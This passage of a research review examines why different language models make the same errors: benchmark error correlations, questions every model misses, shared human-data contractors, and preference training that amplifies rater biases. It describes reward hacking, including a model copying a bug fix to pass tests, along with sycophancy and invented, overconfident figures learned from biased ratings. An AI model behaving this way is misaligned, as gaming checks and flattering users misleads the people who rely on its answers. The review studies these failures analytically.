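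The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough correction. Their mean squared error on these questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If we assume nobody could have done much better than the community, 0.084 is roughly the part of each model's squared error that comes from unpredictable outcomes. That part alone would give the models' errors a correlation of about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.77 is well above this, so the models probably do share mistakes, but fewer than 0.77 suggests. The effective number of 1.2 needs the same caution because it is calculated from that correlation.

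The comparison with humans is also doubtful for this reason. Spiro writes that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, which would make the models' correlation three to five times as high. But that range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on the wisdom of small crowds, and Spiro did not calculate the correlation for the people who forecast these 568 questions. Because their errors would be measured against the same outcomes as the models' errors, their correlation by Spiro's method could be far above 0.3.

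All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14, which is better evidence of a shared tendency. They were most biased on technology questions, where they overestimated by 25 points on average. Before the release of ChatGPT, the Metaculus community had overestimated by the same amount on technology questions, and its biases across five subjects were strongly correlated with the models' (0.87). Spiro infers that the models picked up existing human biases from their training text. That would be a common cause of error, but five subjects are too few to establish it, and the shared outcomes also affect these averages.

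### Newer models and changing provider

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested a much more recent set of 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026. They ranged from the leading commercial models of the time to open models with a few billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | Open models only |
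| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 | Open models only |
| Spiro | 3 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Chen | 67 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

All three companies have since released newer flagship models, so none of these measurements covers the latest generation. Chen's cover the most recent models. They also leave out separate "thinking" versions of models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

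Chen first examined a smaller group of 15 models from nine providers. On a mixture of four older benchmarks, the mean error correlation was 0.46 for pairs of models from different providers and 0.53 for pairs from the same provider. On MMLU-Pro, which is harder, they were 0.38 and 0.40. Only nine of the 105 pairs were from the same provider, so the estimated differences are imprecise, but they are small, as in the HELM regression.

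Asking a different model is still much better than asking the same one again. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from six models of similar accuracy, also on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. Changing the model therefore seems to account for most of the gain in independence, and changing the provider for only a little.

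### Questions that every model gets wrong

MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. Among the 330 problems that all 67 models answered, there were 17 that every model got wrong, which gives a β of 5.2%. The best single model missed 16.4% of the 330, and almost a third of those were problems that every other model also got wrong.

Error correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal how often this happens. A version of Chen's proof needs only four questions and two groups of three models:

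| Question | Wrong among models A, B and C | Wrong among models D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | D, E and F |
| 2 | A and B | D |
| 3 | A and C | E |
| 4 | B and C | F |

Every model here misses two of the four questions, and any two models in the same group have exactly one missed question in common, so the error correlation is zero for every such pair. But A, B and C never all miss the same question, while D, E and F all miss the same one question in four. No calculation from pairwise results can distinguish the two groups, so β has to be counted directly.

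To estimate how much pairwise figures leave out, Chen used them to predict β. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question and fails when that score is below a threshold. It also assumes that the scores follow a joint bell curve, with correlations that Chen fitted to how often each pair of models failed together. The predicted β on MATH-500 was 2.3%, less than half the observed 5.2%.

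The conversion from right-or-wrong marks to hidden scores is easy to get wrong. On MATH-500, the correlation between models' right-or-wrong marks averages 0.53, while the correlation between their hidden scores averages 0.78. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen used 0.53 in a simpler statistical model that applies one average correlation to all pairs. It predicted a β of 0.16%, and the observed rate was 32 times as high as predicted. With the correct value of 0.78, the same statistical model predicts 2.1%, and the observed rate is about 2.5 times as high.

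Chen's explanation for the remaining gap is that some questions defeat all the models at once. If a share π of questions does this, and each model errs independently at a rate α on the rest, then

β = π + (1 − π) × α^N

As the number of models N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and β approaches π. With a π of 5% and an α of 30%, two models both fail on 13.6% of questions, while groups of ten and of a hundred all fail on 5.0%. The bell-curve model's prediction instead keeps falling towards zero. When Chen drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models, that prediction was correct for two models and became steadily worse as the groups grew. Pairwise figures are therefore adequate for someone who consults two models, but they may lead someone who pools dozens to badly overestimate how much protection the extra models give.

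The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so even the lower end is above the prediction, but a few more or fewer problems would change the ratio considerably. Some of the 17 may be very hard. On others, the answer key may be wrong, or the automatic grader may have failed to recognise the form of a correct answer. Chen had already replaced one grader that marked wordy models too harshly. The best model scored 83.6%, so there is probably room for improvement, and versions that reason at length might solve some of the 17.

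Chen repeated the count on other tasks, with fewer models on some of them.

| Task | Models | Questions that every model missed | β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| MATH-Hard, harder mathematics problems | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
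| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The programming result is useful because Chen kept only problems whose official solution passed the grader, which rules out most faults in the answer key. Comparing it with the science result also shows, in real data, how little pairwise correlation reveals about β. The mean error correlation was 0.27 for programming and 0.25 for multiple-choice science, yet all the models failed together on 7.9% of the programming problems and on none of the science questions. The science test had more models, which makes a joint failure less likely, but the answer format probably matters more.

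On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If 52 models guessed independently, they would all be wrong on about one question in three million. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore almost guaranteed unless something draws all the models to wrong answers, so it doesn't show that any of them knew the answer. The HELM and Hugging Face questions are also multiple choice, so they have the same limitation.

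Chen tested the effect of format by removing the options from GPQA-Diamond questions and asking the models to write their own answers. On 79 questions that no model group had failed completely in multiple-choice form, β rose to 12.7%. The average accuracy of the 11 models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%. So removing the options made the questions more difficult as well as harder to guess, and may have made some ambiguous.

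The free-response figure also depends on the grading rule. Chen counted an answer as correct if a majority of five AI judges approved it, which gave a β of 12.7%. Requiring only one approval would have given 3.8%, and requiring all five would have given 24.1%.

### What choosing among models' answers can achieve

The all-wrong rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, limits the accuracy of any method that chooses among several models' answers. A router sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. A majority vote takes the most common answer, and a cascade uses a cheap model first and switches to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is low. Each method returns an answer that one of the models gave, so it is wrong whenever all the models are wrong, and its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. The limit does not apply to a method that writes a new answer,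 for example by combining correct steps from several failed attempts.

The best of the 67 models solves 83.6% of the problems in MATH-500, and another 11.2% are solved by at least one other model. A user choosing among the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%, and would have to recognise the right answer every time to do so, even when only one model gave it.

The four-question example shows how a majority vote can fail even when β is zero. A, B and C never all fail on the same question, so their limit is 100%, but if the questions are yes-or-no, their majority is right only on question 1. D, E and F have a limit of 75%, and a majority vote reaches it because only one of them is wrong on each of questions 2, 3 and 4.

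Real routers and votes fell well short of the limit. On the mixture of older benchmarks, the best of the 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and the limit was 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and none was reliably better than using the best model alone. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a summary of every model's strengths and sent every question to the model that was best overall. Chen suggests that a question's wording gives little indication of which model will be right when the leading models disagree.

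Majority voting usually reduced accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, Chen found that the vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the older benchmarks and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Voting worked better among models of similar accuracy. Three different models of this kind beat three attempts by the best model in all 60 random splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 points.

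## Human-data contractors that serve several developers

The work of human-data contractors is the hardest to observe of the four inputs that rival developers may share. Because the contracts are private, most public knowledge comes from journalists, investors and the contractors' marketing. These sources agree that a small group of firms sells to most of the leading developers. They provide much less information about whether the developers receive the same material.

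### Who supplies whom

Scale AI, which started out paying large crowds of people to label images and answer simple questions, led the market until June 2025. That month Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. TIME wrote then that OpenAI and Google, two of Scale's largest customers, had reportedly begun to wind down their work with it. Both companies declined to comment but pointed TIME to reports that said so. One such report, from Reuters, attributed Google's plan to fear among Meta's rivals that strategic and technical information would leak, as Buteau notes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, adds that Microsoft and xAI also ended their contracts.

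These departures broke a link between Meta and its rivals, but much of the work went to other firms that serve several developers. Surge AI had worked for OpenAI since 2021 and Anthropic since 2022, and Contrary Research also lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI among Surge's past or present customers. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Most of Surge's customers also buy from its competitors.

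Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment business, has grown even faster. In July 2026 The Information reported, from a financial document, that Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from foundation-model developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as major customers. Mercor says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that it has worked with "all of the frontier labs", but this is a sales claim.

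| Contractor | Frontier developers named as customers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Investor's profile by Contrary Research, with starting dates for only two customers |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and Meta until it paused work in 2026 | The Information's reporting, as relayed by 茄子 |
| Scale AI | Meta, and formerly OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI | TIME for OpenAI and Google, Contrary Research for the others |
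| Turing | OpenAI from 2022, and "all the major AI companies" | Contrary Research for OpenAI, a general description in TIME for the rest |
| Handshake | None by name | Its chief executive told TIME that demand tripled after Meta's deal with Scale |

The table probably leaves out many customers, and it cannot show how much each one buys, so a developer that spends $100 million with a contractor looks the same as one that tried it for a month.

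### The breach at Mercor

A security failure at Mercor in March 2026 showed that several AI developers relied on the same contractor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed on March 30 to have stolen four terabytes of the company's data. Mercor confirmed that it had been attacked through LiteLLM, an open-source project. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had hired Mercor, according to Futurism, which cited reporting by New York Magazine. Meta soon paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July.

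A break-in at one contractor could therefore expose information about several competing developers at once. A blog post by ajing (2026) describes stolen files containing training data, scoring guides and preference ratings that Mercor had produced for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. But ajing relied on press and security reports and did not examine the files, and Kannegieter considers it unclear how much customer data the hackers obtained.

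Even if the longer list is right, the breach is only evidence that the customers shared a supplier. Mercor could have kept six customers' projects entirely separate and still had data from all of them stolen by one hacker. But the theft did create a new way for data to spread, because someone offered the files for sale on non-exclusive terms for a reported $1 million. Several buyers could have trained on the same stolen material, including any mistakes in it.

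### American contractors and Chinese developers

American and Chinese developers also share these contractors. In August 2026 Forbes reported that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that summarised the investigation, this rough figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) adds that the figure covers data labelling in general, and that Forbes gave no separate amount for training environments, the simulated workplaces and tasks in which models practise.

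In November, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* linked nine American companies, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, to Chinese developers. The evidence varied by company. Data that ChinaTalk's reporters reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold training environments for software engineering to Alibaba. ChinaTalk's account of Surge's sales to Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.ai relied mainly on Forbes and the research firm SemiAnalysis.

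Chinese customers matter much more to some contractors than to others. They reportedly account for half of AfterQuery's $100 million in annual revenue, but for only 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That 2% is less than about $12 million, since Mercor took in $614 million in the whole first half of the year. Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to two people who knew of the plan and were cited by Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor's competitors have attacked these sales. Куликова writes in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that it was helping customers to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

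Most of this debate is about national security, but it also bears on shared errors. Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic, because the American purchases showed that the products worked. If so, a user who checks an American model against a Chinese one may be comparing two models that practised on some of the same tasks.

### What contractors can pass to more than one customer

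A shared contractor can affect two models loosely, through the people it hires, or very directly, through files that it sells twice.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Surge draws on more than a million people hired through its subsidiary Data Annotation. Futurism reports that Mercor does not tell its workers whose model they are training, so a person could rate answers for two rival developers without knowing it. With thousands of workers, a misconception that most of them hold would matter far more than one person's odd opinions.

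Something like this happened with GoEmotions, a public dataset for which Google had workers in India sort Reddit posts by emotion. Surge relabelled the data in 2022 and, according to Contrary Research, judged 30% of the labels to be severely wrong. For example, the original workers had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge had a reason to report a high figure, because it sells labelling by people who would recognise the sarcasm. Still, such labels probably came from jokes that few of the workers could have been expected to get, rather than from random slips by individual workers.

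Contractors also choose who does the work. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. Applicants to platforms of this kind first talk to an AI interviewer. According to Bianet, it judges how logically they think partly from their cadence, enunciation and pacing. Data Annotation tests applicants on sample tasks and later hides quizzes in their work. These checks presumably remove many careless workers and therefore many errors, but they can also make the remaining workers more alike. If a quiz's answer key contains an error, workers who answer that question correctly will lose points and perhaps their next project, which affects every customer the contractor serves.

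Rating instructions have a more direct effect because they define what counts as a good answer for thousands of raters. Surge's experts write rubrics, scoring guides that divide a good answer into separate points. Even if a developer insists on its own rubric, the person who writes it may recently have written one for a rival. Surge uses this overlap as a selling point, and ChinaTalk found the company's website advertising "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

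Two customers who buy the same ready-made dataset can receive identical errors. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which summarises the Forbes investigation, describes standard "off-the-shelf" datasets that contractors can sell to many buyers. Contractors have a strong incentive to do this because reselling a finished dataset requires almost no new work. The contractor micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on such data, according to a TechCrunch report that Inc. Russia relays. By comparison, Mercor's overall gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, because it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work.

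Training environments can carry faults of a different kind, because they include a program or rubric that scores what the model does. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at environment startups and at new and established AI developers. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, an environment may ask a model to fix a bug in a company's code but give it access to later versions that already contain the fix. A model that copies the fix passes every test. If two developers buy this environment and neither notices the flaw, both will reward their models for cheating in the same way.

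Sharing a contractor can also remove faults. One founder told Barber and Denain that a scoring program needs "many many iterations" before it is robust, so the second customer may get an environment that the contractor has already improved in response to the first customer's complaints. ChinaTalk reports that contractors avoid repeating old mistakes even when they must build a new version for another client. Two developers who each commissioned a separate, hastily built environment might have more faults in total, but fewer in common.

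Developers can also share the firms that test their finished models. The testing firm Irregular was involved in test incidents at both Meta and Google in 2026. A fault in a shared test set-up can make several developers' models appear to fail in the same way, even if their training has nothing in common.

### Following one bias from a checklist to two models

This example is hypothetical, but each step matches something that contractors or developers do. A contractor rates answers to health questions for two developers. Its checklist gives a point for "specific figures", which sounds reasonable because vague answers are often poor. But some questions, such as how often a certain new drug causes headaches, have no reliable figure.

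A rater sees two answers to that question. One admits that there is no good estimate, and the other claims that 4% of patients get headaches. The rater, who may not have time to check the 4% figure, follows the checklist and picks the answer that gives it. A worker whom Bianet interviewed described a client that cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

Suppose this contractor's raters choose the invented figure in 70% of such comparisons, while each developer's other raters, who use different instructions, choose it in 40%. If the contractor supplies a share s of a developer's ratings, the invented figure wins in this proportion of all its comparisons:

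0.7 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.3 × s

| Contractor's share of the ratings | Comparisons in which raters choose the invented figure | Answer that the reward model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | The invented figure |
| 50% | 55% | The invented figure |
| 20% | 46% | The admission that nobody knows |

The reward model gives the higher score to whichever answer wins more than half of the comparisons, and the invented figure wins more than half once the contractor supplies more than a third of the ratings. If the two developers get 60% and 50% of their ratings from this contractor, both models learn to invent figures. If one of them gets only 20%, its other raters outvote the contractor's, and its model learns to admit ignorance. A modest change in how a developer divides its budget could therefore determine whether its model acquires the bias. The cutoff would be less sharp in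 practice, because developers usually limit how far this training can change a model and because a reward model's score depends on many features of an answer.

The bias could also disappear at other points. A careful developer might rewrite the checklist before any rating starts. An expert who reviews a sample of the ratings might look up the 4% figure. Later, either developer might test its model on questions that have no answer and add training examples in which admitting ignorance is correct. But if the contractor's own quality check compares raters with the checklist, it will make the bias worse by marking down the raters who chose the honest answer.

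Even if both models pick up the bias, they may not invent the same number. One might claim 4% and the other 11%. Both would then be wrong on the same questions, which raises their error correlation, ρ, but their agreement when both are wrong could stay low, and a user who compared the two answers would notice the difference. If the contractor had instead sold both developers the same dataset with the 4% in it, both models might well repeat that figure, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A contractor that uses the same people and instructions for both developers but sells them separate data is therefore more likely to create errors that a user can catch by comparing models than one that sells both the same data.

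### What keeps one customer's data apart from another's

Competition gives developers a strong reason to prevent this kind of overlap. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, compared a contractor's customers to carmakers who don't want rivals walking through their factories. Developers' rush to leave Scale suggests that they will give up an established supplier to protect their methods.

Developers can also pay for exclusivity. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments and tasks cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller might set such a price if it otherwise expected to find four or five buyers, although the price also reflects how much a developer values secrecy. Neither Barber and Denain nor ChinaTalk reports what proportion of sales is exclusive, which matters more here than the price.

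Some developers order data to their own specifications. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, Cai describes buyers who already have their own environments and ask contractors only for examples that fit them. Others do the work themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there was "substantially more in-housing" as developers built their own data teams, partly to avoid contractors' margins and partly to keep their priorities confidential. Developers also work with software makers (Anthropic with Benchling, OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe), and these partnerships probably give them data that rivals don't have.

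Chinese developers may depend on American contractors less than the sales figures suggest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited several of them in spring 2026, found that they preferred to build their own data for reinforcement learning, according to bayesiansapien's summary in *Lambert* (2026). Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now run ablations, which compare models trained with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be very poor. Ablations should catch data that make a model worse, but they would miss a bias that also raises the model's scores, as the invented figures might on a test that rewards specific answers.

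A developer with many suppliers seems safer than one with a few. The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many startups, and that individual teams or even individual researchers there often sign their own contracts, while OpenAI manages its suppliers through a central data team. In the example above, if a developer used several small suppliers with different instructions, each would stay below the cutoff of a third.

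Developers that use different suppliers may still get data from the same source. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes Chinese data orders that pass through many layers of subcontractors. In one order worth 5 million yuan, the price had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item by the time the work reached the bottom layer. The subcontractors labelled the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with poor data. Two developers who hire different firms at the top of such a chain could easily get data from the same workers at the bottom, or text from the same chatbot. Staff also move between firms and take what they know with them. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) describes how Mercor tried to hire employees away from micro1 with large cash bonuses.

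### How much difference a shared contractor makes

None of the studies of shared error described so far recorded which contractors worked on which models, so none measures the effect of a shared contractor. Outside researchers would struggle to measure it without the contractors' names. The case that contractors cause shared errors therefore rests on the mechanism and on evidence that contractors' work changes models at all.

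That second kind of evidence is fairly strong. In a guide that EconoTimes describes, Mercor reported training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks that its specialists had prepared. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor has an interest in this result, but if so few tasks can improve a model this much, they can probably teach it mistakes too. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a large part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Both claims are about what the models learned to do, and neither source compared the models' errors with those of other customers' models.

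The HELM results are ambiguous evidence of how much shared contractors contribute to common errors. Two models from the same company usually share contractors, instructions and much else, yet in Kim and colleagues' regression this hardly raised their agreement on wrong answers. Contractors may have little influence on the mistakes that exam questions reveal, or rival companies may already share so much that belonging to the same company adds little. The HELM models also predate the boom in training environments, so the result may be weak evidence about models that developers trained in 2026.

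To separate these explanations, researchers could train some copies of an open model on ratings from a single contractor and others on ratings from different contractors, keeping the prompts and the number of ratings the same. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison with shared and separate records. If the copies with a common contractor missed more of the same questions than the others did, the contractor would be the likely cause.

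OpenAI's and Google's break with Scale in 2025 allows a cheaper but much rougher test. If shared contractors contribute to shared errors, OpenAI's and Google's later models should have fewer errors in common with Meta's than their earlier models did, after adjusting for accuracy. But the developers also changed their training methods and added far more reinforcement learning over the same period, and Meta kept buying from Mercor, which also served OpenAI and Google, until the breach.

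## Similar methods of preference training

Rival developers that share no contractor may still use ratings to train their models in much the same way. The standard method of preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If two developers' raters have the same slight bias, their models can therefore make the same mistake.

### From paired answers to a new model

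The developer usually starts with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and has it write several answers to each of many prompts. Raters see the answers in pairs and pick the better one, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters will choose one over the other:

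P(raters choose answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward 1 − reward 2)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if answer 1 scores one point more. The fitting program adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

Next, the developer trains the main model to write answers with high scores. A model that pursued the score alone might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer also penalizes it for moving far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this standard objective, which is the average reward minus a constant, τ, times the distance between the new model's probabilities and the starting model's. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.)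 A large τ keeps the new model close to the old one. If the training worked perfectly, it would give every possible answer this probability:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / τ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

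### How one bias can reach two different models

In the previous section's example, a contractor's checklist led raters to prefer an invented figure for how often a drug causes headaches to an honest admission that nobody knows. Suppose two developers each get 60% of their ratings from that contractor, so that raters choose the invented figure in 58% of comparisons. Before preference training, model A invents a figure 20% of the time and model B 60% of the time. With only these two answers, the formula becomes

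new odds of inventing a figure = starting odds × (58/42)^(1/τ)

| | Model A invents a figure | Model B invents a figure | Both do, if asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| τ = 1 | 26% | 67% | 17% |
| τ = 0.2 | 56% | 88% | 49% |
| τ = 0.1 | 86% | 97% | 84% |

With a τ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an invented figure by 25. Raters preferred the invented figure by only 58 to 42, but Model A, which used to answer honestly four times out of five, now usually invents one. The two models began with opposite tendencies and now nearly always give the same kind of answer.

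The shared method would not have this effect without the shared bias. If model B's developer had bought only 20% of its ratings from the contractor, raters would have chosen the invented figure in 46% of comparisons. With the same τ of 0.1, model B would then invent a figure 23% of the time instead of 60%, and the two models would have switched places in how often they invent figures.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model. A model that invents a figure only 0.1% of the time would do so 2.5% of the time after the same training. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that a model that is nearly certain of its answer hardly changes, so biased ratings should do the most harm on questions where the starting models are undecided.

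A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by generating several answers and returning the one with the highest score. If the developer generated ten answers from model A, at least one would contain an invented figure 89% of the time, and the reward model would give such an answer the highest score.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They proved that preference training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeable answers have a higher average value of exp(reward/τ) than corrections (averaged suitably over prompts). Because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and the models' behaviour shifted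 in every set-up they tested.

Several developers have disclosed that they use preference training. Anthropic engages workers for preference selection, and Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a change in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) has published the full training sequence for its open model Tülu 3, which consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Outsiders cannot tell from these disclosures whether two frontier developers use similar reward models, similar values of τ or some of the same ratings.

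### Raters prefer familiar wording

A bias that most people share can affect rival developers' models even when the developers hire different raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters systematically favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

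*Verbalized Sampling* tested whether raters prefer typical answers, using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The test used 6,874 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt and scoring equally for correctness. It measured how typical each answer was by the probability a pretrained model gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. When an answer's advantage in typicality over its rival went from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 percentage points with probabilities from Meta's Llama 3.1 and by 19 points with those from Z.ai's GLM 4.5. Pretrained models from two developers thus both predicted the same raters' preferences, which suggests that the models largely agree on what typical text looks like.

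To see what this does in training, suppose that the reward is an answer's true quality plus a bonus of w times the logarithm of its starting probability. Putting this into the formula gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + w/τ) × exp(quality / τ)

Among equally good answers, training then makes the starting model's most likely answer even more likely. With a w of 0.2 and a τ of 0.1, the exponent is 3, so if there are two equally good answers with starting probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 77%. The same answer would also become more likely in a rival model that started with it as the most likely answer, but in a rival that started with it at 40%, its probability would fall to 23%, and the two models would become less alike. If each model's own probabilities determine the bonus, the bias makes rival models more alike only where pretraining has already given them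 the same most likely answers.

The researchers estimated w at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two pretrained models, but these values shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The data are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how strongly it affects training. The two answers in each pair were also equally correct, so the test can't show whether raters would choose a familiar falsehood over an unfamiliar truth. Such a preference would matter much more for shared errors, and the research on reading ease makes it plausible.

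Preference training seems to suppress a model's less typical answers without erasing them. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, but it tells five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, this kind of request made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when they were supposed to choose evenly among several.

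### Biases that reward models share

Commercial developers keep their reward models private, but some other developers have published theirs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the published models, including the one at the top of a public ranking.

| What the researchers varied | Result | Same direction in all five? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt about a wrong answer | Every reward model scored the wrong answer higher without the doubt | Yes |
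| A wrong answer suggested by the user | The reward models scored a wrong answer highest on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | Yes |
| Length of a correct answer | The oldest reward model favoured long answers, and several newer ones penalized them | No |
| Position of the correct option in a list | Every reward model favoured some positions | No |
| Similarity to a particular language model's style | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 in size on average | No |

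Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" even to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they more often scored a wrong answer above the correct one. Training on such scores teaches a model to sound certain when it shouldn't.

Three of the five reward models came from the same training pipeline, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. But the other two, from AllenAI and OpenAssistant, had the same biases towards confidence and agreement. Fein and colleagues did not examine how training on these scores affects a language model.

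The result for length shows how developers' corrections can make reward models differ. Raters' preferred answers tend to be longer, so older reward models learned to favour length. The developers of newer ones tried to remove this bias from their data, and some overcorrected. Their reward models picked a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem more often when the correct one was padded to about 480 words and the wrong one was about 180 than when the correct one was short.

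Correcting a bias toward long answers may also make another bias worse. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), sycophancy and expressed confidence are the features most likely to replace length. Two developers who both correct the harmless-looking length bias might then share a more harmful one. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study of training with rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, so models trained this way wrote more. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases, including a tendency to reward answers that reuse the question's words.

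Giving raters different principles does not necessarily prevent bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma acted as an AI rater and chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy. Developers who look for this bias can reduce it. When the researchers penalized sycophancy more heavily in the reward, the trained models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it.

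Fein and colleagues also reduced the biases towards confidence and particular lengths by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. The technique failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users' wrong answers had side effects, such as less agreement with their right ones. Sycophancy may therefore be among the biases in the table that are most likely to survive in several developers' models.

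### Error correlation before and after DPO

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (June 2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues measured how DPO affects errors. They simulated markets in which ten copies of one language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Each trial used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The copies traded in random order over three rounds. Each saw the current price and bet on its answer only if its stated confidence was above that price.

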